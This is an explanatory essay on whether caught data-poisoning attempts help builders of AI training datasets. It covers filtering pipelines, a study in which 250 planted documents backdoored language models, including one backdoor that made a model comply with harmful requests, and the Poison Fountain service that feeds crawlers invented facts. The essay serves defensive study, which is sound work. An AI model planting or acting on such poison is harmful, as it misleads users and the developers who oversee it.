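# Whether failed attacks and sabotage attempts help the people who build AI training datasets

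## What dataset builders throw away, and the claim that saboteurs help them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to continue ordinary text, most of which comes from the public web. In fine-tuning, the later and smaller stages, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by training it on good answers to questions. The people who build datasets for pretraining and fine-tuning throw away most of what they collect. Nearly all of what they discard is just low-quality text, such as spam, menus, fragments and duplicates, but people planted a small part of it to make the model worse.

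Some observers think these saboteurs end up helping the builders, because a caught attack gives them an example they didn't have to create. This is partly true, but what a builder can do with the example depends on where the attack failed and whether anyone noticed that it was an attack.

### One web page in a curation pipeline

A curation pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a training set. A filter is any rule or trained classifier used to decide whether to keep an item. Open projects publish a great deal about their pipelines, while the large laboratories publish little. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how much data was lost at each step.

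Take a page on a hobbyist's site that explains how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It has eight paragraphs of plain English, a menu, a "read more" link and a line that gives the Earth's radius as 6,371 kilometres. Suppose that Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web for anyone to download, has captured the page several times. The Olmo 3 team started from 104 of Common Crawl's releases, which run from mid-2013 to late 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Software extracted the text from each page, and the text then went through these filters:

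| Filter | What it removes | Share of all documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Pages with banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Stock phrases and lines full of numbers, and any document left empty without them | 2.8% |
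| Language | Documents that a classifier does not score as English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Documents with under five sentences, or with too many odd ones | 3.7% |

The hobbyist's page loses only its "read more" line at this stage. About 15% of the documents, or 38.7 billion, remained. Removing exact duplicates cut that number by two thirds, so only one capture of the page is left if its text never changed. The team then looked for near-duplicates, documents whose short word sequences overlap by roughly 80% or more, and kept the most recent version of each. After a final step to remove long repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left, under 4% of the original pool.

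Other builders run similar steps in a different order. The pipeline in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used public dataset of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), removes duplicates before applying some of the quality rules. Builders differ more over what to do with quality scores. The Olmo 3 team used them to decide how often to repeat a document in training. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, a stricter offshoot of FineWeb, trained a classifier on a language model's ratings of how educational each page was, then deleted pages that scored below a cut-off. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so choosing 3 over 2 discards about four trillion more tokens.

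A rejected example, meaning any item that a pipeline, a person or a model has turned down, is not necessarily a bad one. *FineWeb2* (2025), for example, started with the roughly 60% of web text that FineWeb's English filter had excluded and turned it into a dataset for other languages.

Some dataset builders keep the documents they reject. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* repository, for example, has held a folder of removed documents for Mesopotamian Arabic. In other cases the raw archive stays public, so anyone with the published rules can work out what those rules removed. Later users would most want a note of why each document was removed, and a count of documents per filter is a poor substitute for that.

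None of the filters above tests whether a page is true. The hobbyist's page would still pass them all if it gave the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of 6,371. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of online conflict over AI, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that such pipelines rest on the strong assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. Cost is a major reason the filters don't check facts. The Olmo 3 team spent about $11,300 on all the filtering in the table, or under five cents per million documents, which is too little to pay for fact-checking.

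### Why a few hundred documents can matter

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Someone who deliberately altered the figure for the Earth's radius, hoping that a model would learn it, would be poisoning the data in a diffuse way. A backdoor is a narrower behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

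In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that, at least for a simple attack, the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, so larger datasets would take more poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

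The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

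The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the team planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This changes what a builder needs from a filter. If an attacker places 25,000 poisoned pages, a filter that stops 99 of every 100 still lets 250 through.

The result has fairly serious limits. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Attackers also have to get their pages into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the harder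 part.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. This is the most respectable version of the claim that saboteurs help, since a poisoning attack leaves evidence the defender can find, though the defender still has to look for it. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should treat data pipelines as manufacturers treat supply chains, checking sources more closely and filtering harder, and should not rely on the size of a dataset to protect them.

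### Three events that go by the name of a failed attack

When a filter or reviewer rejects a poisoned document before training, the document becomes useful only once someone recognises it as poison. The Olmo 3 team discarded about 243 billion documents. Any poison among them was removed for being too short or for being a copy, and was not labelled as poison.

In other cases the model trains on the poison and it has no visible effect, as in the runs with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues knew about those documents because they had planted them, but an ordinary builder would see a working model and have no reason to search. The documents are presumably still harmful, because if the total is what matters, only 150 more are needed to reach 250.

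In the remaining case, which involves no training data, someone tries to trick a model that is already in use, say by talking a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse, and the model resists. If the company keeps its logs, it has a record of both the attempt and the refusal, but someone still has to find that conversation among all the harmless ones.

### Poison Fountain and the argument over it

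Poison Fountain prompted public discussion of the claim that saboteurs help dataset builders. It is a web service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and the press began covering it in January 2026. Site owners take part by setting up a web server to forward crawlers' requests to the service, which returns a newly generated document with invented facts or broken program logic instead of the requested page.

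The project says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because it agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism, another news site, repeats the claim, but it rests on that person's word. The operation that Zhang and colleagues could observe looks smaller. They report that the developer operates the service, wrote 53.6% of the posts on its Reddit forum, and announced 11 new versions of the generator there between February and June 2026.

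People disagree about whether any of this works. Zhang and colleagues found 43 Reddit threads that made testable claims about the output of poisoning services and similar tools. In 11 of them, people asserted that the output gets past training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

Short versions of these arguments appear in *Poison Fountain*, a thread that the user atomic128 started on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The commenters are mostly anonymous and offer no measurements, so their comments count only as arguments.

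One commenter imagines the laboratories thanking the project for its free work. They would collect the poison, use it to improve their cleaning tools, and keep digital fingerprints of it to catch other copies. The fingerprints would catch little, since each matches only an exact copy and nearly every response from the service is new. The rest of the argument is stronger. Poison Fountain has to publish its address to recruit site owners, so anyone can request documents from it and know that they are poison. Provenance, the record of where an item came from, supplies the label that the unmarked poison in a reject pile lacks. The commenter does not address whether a filter trained on these documents would recognise poison from other sources.

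Someone answered that "any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve". The worry is that a filter strict enough to stop all poison would also reject a lot of good data (false positives). Others in the thread replied that detection is trivial, and that word statistics or a small language model would be enough. Elsewhere in the thread, when somebody suggested that the laboratories could use a language model to detect poison, another user posted a sample from the service and challenged them to find the errors at a glance. The sample was a program about satellites, with the Earth's radius set to 7,381 kilometres and a minus sign where the formula needs a plus. It contains very little that a test for strange-looking text could detect.

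A filter that wrongly rejects some good documents would probably still leave a builder with enough data. If it rejected one good document in a thousand, it would discard about 9.7 million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents, or 0.1%. But it would be hard to learn about poisoning from the rejected documents. If only hundreds or thousands of documents are poisoned, the base rate (the share of bad items among all the items a filter sees) is tiny, so almost all the rejected documents would be good.

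Opponents of AI crawlers also argue that a site serving poison withholds its real pages, even if every filter works perfectly. A builder who detects the poison and discards it has an example of poison but still lacks the real page, which might have been a good explanation of how the Earth looks from orbit. Commenters who doubt this say that a company can fetch the real page through an ordinary browser, as a human visitor would. Sites can also withhold pages without poison by blocking crawlers, and many do. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, a standard web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Poison is therefore only one cause of the loss, but anyone who credits saboteurs with supplying training material for filters should also count the pages they withheld.

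One commenter also pointed out a difference between Poison Fountain and the 250-document study. The study's attack taught a single association through many similar documents, while Poison Fountain's documents each contain different errors and share no trigger. So we can't infer from the figure of 250 how many Poison Fountain documents it would take to do harm, or whether they would do any.

### What a builder can do with a caught item

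The most obvious use for a bad item that a builder has caught and identified is to train a filter. The item serves as a negative example, meaning one labeled as bad, and the filter learns to separate it from acceptable material. A bolder use is to train the language model itself on the item, clearly marked as bad, so that the model learns what to avoid. Poison Fountain's output could in principle serve either purpose, since its origin is enough to label it as bad.

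Undoing an attack requires poisoned data that a model has already trained on. A builder who finds even some of this data may be able to use it to remove the attack's effect from the model. Attempted attacks on a model already in use can also help make that system harder to attack, if the company uses the logged conversations to train the model or the filters around it.

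## What a rejected example can teach that clean data cannot

A builder who trains a filter on rejected documents assumes that they contain information the accepted documents lack. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a version of this problem in language learning, asking whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone. He proved that for some collections of possible languages no number of correct sentences is enough, but that the learner can succeed if it also sees incorrect sentences labelled as incorrect.

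### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences, and a learner as any rule that turns the sentences seen so far into a guess about the language. The learner is given the set of candidate languages. It then receives correct sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every sentence in the language appears at least once. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

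Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that works for numbers as well as sentences. Suppose the acceptable items are the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit, or else all the whole numbers, with no limit. The learner sees acceptable numbers and has to work out the limit, if there is one. An adversary who chooses the order can defeat any learner:

1. The adversary shows the number 1 over and over until the learner guesses that the limit is 1. The learner must guess this eventually, because the limit might really be 1, in which case it will never see anything else.
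2. The adversary adds the number 2, then repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses that the limit is 2.
3. The adversary carries on in the same way with 3, 4 and every later number.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, the adversary repeats the same numbers forever, and the learner never finds that limit. If the learner never gets stuck, the adversary eventually shows every whole number. The right answer is then that there is no limit, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that answer.

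Correct examples can't show that a guess is too broad. If the limit is 5 and the learner guesses that there is no limit, every acceptable number it sees will fit the guess. Similarly, a filter that accepts any figure for the Earth's radius will accept every correct page about the Earth.

Labelled mistakes solve this problem. The learner can guess "no limit" until it sees a number marked unacceptable, then guess one less than the smallest such number so far. If the limit is 5, the number 6 will eventually appear, labelled unacceptable, and the guess will be right from then on.

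Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from correct sentences alone. As Johnson states her result, every language in the collection must contain some finite set of sentences that no smaller candidate inside that language also contains. The set of all whole numbers fails this test, since any finite set of numbers also fits under some limit. The difficulty therefore depends on how the candidates overlap, not on how complex each language is. Johnson points out that even an infinite collection is trivial to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence.

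Many ordinary collections overlap in the troublesome way. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of the regular languages, which are roughly the sets of strings that a basic search pattern can describe. Labels make a much larger family of languages learnable, but Johnson notes that Gold's learners, which had to be computer programs, fail even with labels on the class of all languages whose sentences a program can check.

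### The same line in hallucination detection

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction for hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. They represent the truth as a set of statements and the model as the set of statements it can output. The model hallucinates if any of its statements is not in the set of true ones. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model hallucinates.

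They proved that such a detector exists for a collection of possible truths if and only if a learner could identify the truth from correct examples in Gold's sense. One direction is easy, because anyone who has identified the truth can compare the model's statements with it. For the other direction, they built a learner out of a detector. If a candidate truth is missing a true statement, the learner drops that candidate when the statement appears. If a candidate is too broad, the learner runs the detector on it as though it were a language model, and the detector eventually reports a hallucination.

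The example with whole numbers shows how detection fails. Take a model that can output every whole number. The adversary shows 1 until the verdict is "hallucinates", which must happen because the limit might be 1, then adds 2 and waits for the same verdict, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the model was never wrong, yet the detector has accused it infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different collection, the multiples of each whole number, but that one is actually easy. A learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far and will end up right. The slip doesn't affect their theorem.)

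When the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose members can be written out as a list. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false so far. If it would, the detector concludes that the model hallucinates, and otherwise it passes the model for now. Every statement eventually appears with a label, so the detector eventually catches any falsehood the model would produce.

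This detector never generalises from one false statement to another. It works like the list of digital fingerprints that the Hacker News commenter proposed for Poison Fountain's output, but it also assumes that every possible fingerprint will eventually arrive. Builders need a filter that recognises poison it hasn't seen before, and the proof gives no reason to expect one.

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and they cite experiments consistent with it. In one, a classifier trained on sentences marked as correct or incorrect clearly outperformed methods based on the model's own probabilities. But the classifier also used the model's internal states, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

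### What "in the limit" leaves out

Both results concern what is possible in the limit, after an unlimited number of examples. They don't give the number of examples a learner needs, and in general no fixed number is enough. Johnson considers two languages that share some sentences. If the learner has to be right after a set number of examples, an adversary can use only shared sentences for those examples and decide afterwards which language they came from. Labels don't solve this, because the adversary can choose labelled examples on which both languages agree. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples needed as an open question, along with what happens when some labels are wrong. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) raises a related worry that a program that produces sentences can have a guarantee in the limit while its mistakes over any finite stretch remain uncontrolled.

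To learn from an absence, a learner needs some idea of how often the missing item ought to have appeared. One could argue that if a filter has seen a million pages about the Earth and none gave its radius as 7,381 kilometres, it can treat that figure as suspicious. The philosopher Jesse Prinz made a similar suggestion about children, who might treat a failed prediction about what adults will say as a kind of correction. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, including those that reason this way. Showing the examples in random order doesn't help these learners either, since Karbasi and colleagues say their results carry over to data drawn at random.

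Builders do often have some idea, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on these theorems. Johnson himself thinks Gold's theorem has little bearing on how children learn, because it requires success even on bizarre sequences of sentences that no child would meet. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but makes no practical difference to people who use calculators. Builders do face real adversaries, but a poisoner controls a tiny share of the data and can't arrange the rest.

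Poisoning also violates an assumption behind both results. Gold assumed that every sentence presented as correct was correct, and Karbasi and colleagues set aside the possibility of corrupted training data. The lesson for dataset building is therefore fairly modest. A labelled bad item can rule out an overly broad rule that no good item could rule out.

### What a classifier learns from both kinds of item

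A little arithmetic shows what good items leave out when the number of examples is finite. Suppose a builder collects equal numbers of good and bad documents, N of each, and describes every document by some features x, such as its length and vocabulary. Write p_good(x) for the share of good documents with features x, and p_bad(x) for the share of bad ones. (For features that vary continuously, these are probability densities.) The collection then contains about N × p_good(x) good documents with features x and N × p_bad(x) bad ones. The fraction of these documents that are good is

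p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_bad(x))

The N cancels. With enough data, an ordinary classifier trained to predict the labels will approximate this fraction. The builder can estimate p_good(x) from good documents alone, but the formula also includes p_bad(x), which requires another source.

Suppose that hobbyists' pages about satellites and pages listing product names each make up one in 1,000 good documents. Among bad documents, the satellite pages are one in 100,000 and the product lists are one in ten. The formula gives 0.99 for the satellite pages and 0.01 for the product lists. A filter trained only on good documents can't distinguish them, because they are equally rare in its training data. Using such a filter to reject rare documents amounts to assuming that bad documents are spread evenly over every possible kind of page.

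A builder usually also has the unfiltered crawl, which mixes good and bad documents, and could in principle subtract the good ones to see what remains. That might work for spam, which is common, but it would not find 250 poisoned documents among Olmo 3's 9.7 billion, or about one in 39 million.

Using equal numbers of good and bad documents is convenient, but a builder has to correct for it before using the classifier on real data. A score of 0.01 means that bad documents outnumber good ones by 99 to 1 among documents with that score in the balanced collection. But if only one real document in 10,000 is bad, a real document with that score is still about 99% likely to be good.

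More bad examples won't help a classifier if its features don't capture what is wrong with them. A page altered to give the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres has the same length and nearly the same vocabulary as the original. If the bad documents are all altered copies of good ones, and x records only surface features like length and vocabulary, then p_good(x) and p_bad(x) are nearly equal everywhere and the classifier's score will stay near one half.

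### Near misses

A bad example is far more useful when it differs from a good one in only one way. Patrick Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, an MIT thesis that became a book chapter in 1975, described programs that learned concepts from scenes built with toy blocks. The best-known concept is the arch, which is two upright blocks with a third lying across the top. A pile of blocks on the floor isn't an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that a program can't determine which difference matters. An arch whose uprights have been pushed together until they touch is no longer an arch either, but only one thing has changed, so the gap between the uprights must be part of what makes it an arch.

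Winston used the term "near miss" for a negative example that differs from an acceptable item in only one or a few respects. Near misses make the reason for a rejection much easier to identify. If a rejected item differs from a good one in a single respect, that difference explains the rejection, whereas ten differences leave 1,023 possible explanations, because any one or any combination of them could be responsible.

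The hobbyist's page with one altered figure is a near miss if the builder also has the original to compare it with. Poison Fountain doesn't supply the original, and its program about satellites contained at least two errors. A builder could turn the program into near misses by correcting the errors, but someone has to know the right radius and formula first.

Suppose a filter scores every document from 0 to 1, and documents are good up to some unknown boundary and bad beyond it. The highest-scoring good document the builder knows of is at 0.6. If the only rejected document is at 0.9, the boundary could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. A rejected document at 0.65 would narrow that range to between 0.6 and 0.65. If the builder sets the cut-off in the middle of the range, the largest possible error falls from 0.15 to 0.025.

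A new good document can be just as informative. With a reject at 0.9, a good document at 0.85 would also narrow the interval to 0.05. At least in this simple case, bad data can be as informative as clean data when it lies close to the boundary and the builder has reliable examples from the other side.

Random rejects locate the boundary slowly. Suppose the true boundary is at 0.62 and rejects are spread evenly between there and 1. The closest of n random rejects lies on average 0.38/(n + 1) above the boundary, so it takes about a dozen to locate it as closely as a single reject at 0.65 does. Real rejects are less informative than this, because most of what a web pipeline discards is far from acceptable. Real documents also vary in thousands of ways rather than one, and a near miss locates the boundary only for documents similar to it.

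In Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, a teacher chose the examples to be instructive. Murdock (1997) describes them as "a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples". An attacker isn't trying to teach, but has a reason to make poisoned documents resemble good ones, because they have to get past the filter. This is probably the best argument that sabotage can be more useful than ordinary junk, since spam and broken web pages rarely come so close to being acceptable.

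### When a rejected item is worth keeping

Reliable labels matter more for documents near the boundary. Suppose the document at 0.65 was a false positive and the true boundary is at 0.8. A filter that uses the label will throw away every good document between 0.65 and 0.8. The same mistake at 0.9 wouldn't have moved the cut-off nearly as far. Reviewers are also most likely to make mistakes on documents near the boundary. Provenance can settle some of these cases, as it does for documents requested directly from Poison Fountain.

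The builder also needs to know why an item was rejected. If someone trained a quality filter with Olmo 3's discarded duplicates as negative examples, the same text would be labeled both good and bad, and the classifier would learn to rate good pages as equally likely to be either. Using the documents that FineWeb's English filter excluded would be similarly useless, because the classifier would learn that other languages are low-quality. Even a correct label of "poison" gives only part of the reason, because it doesn't show which line of the program is wrong.

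The value of a rejected example also depends on its novelty. Once the builder has a reliable reject at 0.65, another at 0.9 adds nothing. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were so alike that a filter that had learned from a handful would gain little from the next hundred. Poison Fountain's output is more varied and so might teach more, but if the generator keeps making the same few kinds of mistake, the thousandth document may add little that the first fifty didn't.

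Finally, the bad examples have to resemble future attacks. A classifier learns p_bad(x) from the bad items in its training set. If those are all gibberish, it may get very good at spotting gibberish and still pass a page with one altered constant. The builder's collection is also skewed because it contains only the attacks that somebody caught.

### A generator can choose what it produces

A filter has to classify every document it receives, including those that attackers designed to be difficult. A generative model, such as a language model, produces its own documents, so it can avoid difficult cases. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives an example from programming: a model that writes Python doesn't need to recover the language's complete grammar, as long as it keeps producing valid programs.

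The number example shows how large the difference can be. If every candidate set also includes all the negative whole numbers, those are always acceptable and only the limit on the positive numbers is unknown. Gold's argument still applies, so no learner can reliably find the limit from acceptable numbers alone. But a generator that produces only new negative numbers will never make a mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a generator can learn from correct sentences alone. For any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, there is a procedure that is given only correct sentences and after some finite point produces only new, correct ones. Each language must be infinite, or the generator would run out of new sentences. No such guarantee exists for identifying the language or detecting hallucinations, so a generator needs negative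 examples much less than a classifier does.

During pretraining, a language model learns by raising the probability of the text in its training data, which makes all other text slightly less likely because probabilities add up to one. In effect, it estimates p_good(x), the distribution of accepted documents, and makes no direct use of p_bad(x), the distribution of rejected ones. Adding a rejected document without marking it would make the model more likely to produce similar text, so builders normally leave rejected documents out.

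The safe generator avoids errors by limiting its range, though. The one that sticks to negative numbers never produces a positive number, although many are acceptable. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most collections of languages, a generator can't both avoid errors and cover everything acceptable if it learns from correct examples alone. This holds at least for a large class of models that includes those trained to predict the next token. With negative examples as well, a generator can do both for any countable collection.

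Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why feedback after pretraining is useful, such as in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how many bad answers a real model would need.

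## How filters are trained on rejected documents

The builders of the best-known web filters mostly use ordinary web pages as their "bad" training examples, including many that earlier filters had accepted. They rely less on rejected documents, even though a person or a program has already judged those to be bad.

To build a learned quality filter, a builder collects examples of good and bad documents, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier has to be small because it must score billions of documents. The builder picks a threshold, discards the documents that score below it, and trains language models on the rest to see whether their benchmark scores improve.

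This last step determines what "quality" means. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for pretraining, and says this prediction is only a proxy for benchmark performance. Benchmarks are a poor test of whether a filter removes poison because they can easily miss a backdoor.

### DCLM's bad examples had already passed a filter

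*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM, a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data. Participants filter the same pool of web text and train models on the result with a fixed recipe. The DCLM team built its own filter with fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document. The team trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones.

Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. The rest came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its top-scoring answer and skipped threads that had fewer than three comments or whose best answer scored below 5.

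The bad examples were a random sample from the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb's rules had already removed spam and duplicates, so many of these documents were presumably fine.

The team kept the top 10% of documents and measured the effect on 22 benchmark tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models with about a billion parameters improved from 27.5 to 30.2. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, using question-and-answer texts as the good examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia articles. Keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. The team used the same kind of bad examples throughout, so we can't tell from these experiments whether real rejects would have worked better.

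It may seem odd that a classifier can learn from "bad" examples that are partly good. The formula from the previous section explains why it can. Suppose a share g of ordinary web documents are good. Then the share of web documents with features x is

p_web(x) = g × p_good(x) + (1 − g) × p_bad(x)

Write r for p_good(x) / p_bad(x), which says how much more typical x is of good documents than of bad ones. Dividing p_good(x) by p_web(x) gives

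r / (g × r + 1 − g)

This rises whenever r rises, so a classifier trained against ordinary web text will rank documents in the same order as one trained against purely bad text. A builder needs only that order to keep the top 10%. The scores themselves will differ. In the earlier example, satellite pages scored 0.99 and product lists 0.01. If half of ordinary web text is good, training against it changes those scores to about 0.66 and 0.02.

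The argument depends on the good examples resembling the good documents on the web. DCLM's good examples are nearly all questions and answers, while good web pages come in many other forms. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the extreme scores from a classifier trained in the same way and found well-formed text at the very bottom of the ranking. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat text that isn't in question-and-answer form, such as news articles, as low quality.

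This kind of training uses almost no poisoned documents. If 250 of them were among the 9.7 billion documents that passed Olmo 3's filters, a random sample of 200,000 would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including any. The classifier can only score poison by how closely it resembles the good examples. Zhang and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

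*Olmo 3* used nearly the same design for Dolma 3, its pretraining dataset. The team added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples and used 30 gigabytes of text from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb as the bad examples. They then sorted documents into 24 topics and ranked each document only within its topic, so the hobbyist's page about satellites would be compared with other science pages and not with recipes.

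In one example, the team used these rankings to leave out the bottom 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times each. They found that repeating the best text worked better than keeping the top quarter of documents once each. A low score therefore meant only that other documents on the same topic looked more like the good examples.

### Scores from a language model

According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the ratings behind the FineWeb-Edu classifier came from the language model Llama 3, which scored 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5. The makers told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages. FineWeb-Edu has no separate collection of bad documents, so the negative class is every page that scores below 3, which could include an accurate restaurant review.

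The filter makes many mistakes even by its own standard. The model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the classifier's predictions with Llama 3's ratings on 46,867 pages it was not trained on. The classifier rejected 1,660 (38%) of the 4,339 pages that Llama 3 had rated 3 or higher. Of these, 1,473 were borderline, with a rating of 3 and a prediction of 2. The classifier also kept 834 pages that Llama 3 had rated below 3.

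The card gives an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class's pages that the classifier finds. The 82% seems to be an average of the scores for accepted and rejected pages. For accepted pages alone, the card's counts give about 68%.

The filter still improved a model with 1.71 billion parameters, raising its score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57% and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 33% to 37%. A builder with plenty of text can evidently lose over a third of the pages they want and still end up with a better model.

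Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, describe a newer pipeline from the Chinese company Meituan. They had GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents and trained a 300-million-parameter model to reproduce its ratings. The pipeline removes any document that scores below a threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Here, too, the filter rejects documents for low scores, and its training does not identify attacks.

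The 2024 filters are also still in use. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run meant to be fully auditable, took most of its web text from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and relied on their quality filters instead of building new ones.

### Filters that learn from hostile submissions

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) distinguish between filters that define what to keep and filters that define what to remove. DCLM's classifier is the first kind, and it removes any text that doesn't resemble what it was trained to keep. Toxicity filters are the second kind, and the one that Longpre and colleagues tested was trained on forum comments that people had rated for insults, threats and obscenity. They found that removing toxic text made models less toxic but also worse at other tasks, whereas removing low-quality text improved performance even though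 it left less data.

A filter trained on poisoned documents that were caught would also have examples of what to remove. The closest working precedents are email spam filters and the programs that detect vandalism on Wikipedia, because both learn from material that people submitted in bad faith.

An early and influential kind of spam filter counted how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted mail, then combined the counts for the words in a new message. Modern filters use many more signals, such as the sender's history, but they still depend on examples of both kinds. Recipients supply many of the labels by marking messages as spam or moving them out of the spam folder. Some labels arrive within minutes of a new campaign, so the provider can respond while it is still running. Providers also set up addresses that no real person uses. Any message sent there is almost certainly spam,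 regardless of its content, just as any document requested from Poison Fountain is known to be poison. Large providers claim to block nearly all spam, but they measure this themselves, and spammers also try to corrupt the labels.

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit its articles, so vandals can insert insults or false facts. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run on the English Wikipedia, reverts suspected vandalism within seconds. It learned from edits that volunteers had classified by hand, and editors can report its mistakes for review. Its operators set its threshold based on how many good edits they are willing to see wrongly reverted. At that threshold, the program misses a good deal of vandalism, which is left for human editors to find.

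The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, also runs newer "revert-risk" models, which estimate the chance that other editors will undo an edit. The models are trained on the record of which past edits people undid. Every language edition produces this record, so nobody has to label edits specially for training. But editors also undo changes because they disagree with them or because a source is missing, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean vandalism.

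Wikipedia's records have an advantage over a web crawl because each edit comes with the version before it. A vandalised article can often be compared with a correct original that differs only slightly. Once an editor has reverted the change, the reason is fairly easy to see.

No one reads most of the documents in a pretraining dataset, so its builders have no equivalent of the email recipient who reports spam or the Wikipedia editor who reverts vandalism. If a poisoned document affects the model, users may encounter the effect months later, with no indication of which document caused it.

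### Why most rejects would be good documents

Email and Wikipedia filters also have far more bad items to learn from than filters for training datasets do. Suppose a builder has 10 million documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. The filter rejects 990 poisoned documents and 99,990 good ones, so under 1% of the documents it rejects are poisoned.

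The table applies the same filter to 10 million items with different base rates. The shares for vandalism and spam are round numbers chosen to show the effect.

| Bad items | Assumed share of all items | Bad items removed | Good items removed | Share of rejects that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Vandalism | 1 in 20 | 495,000 | 95,000 | 84% |
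| Spam | 1 in 2 | 4,950,000 | 50,000 | 99% |

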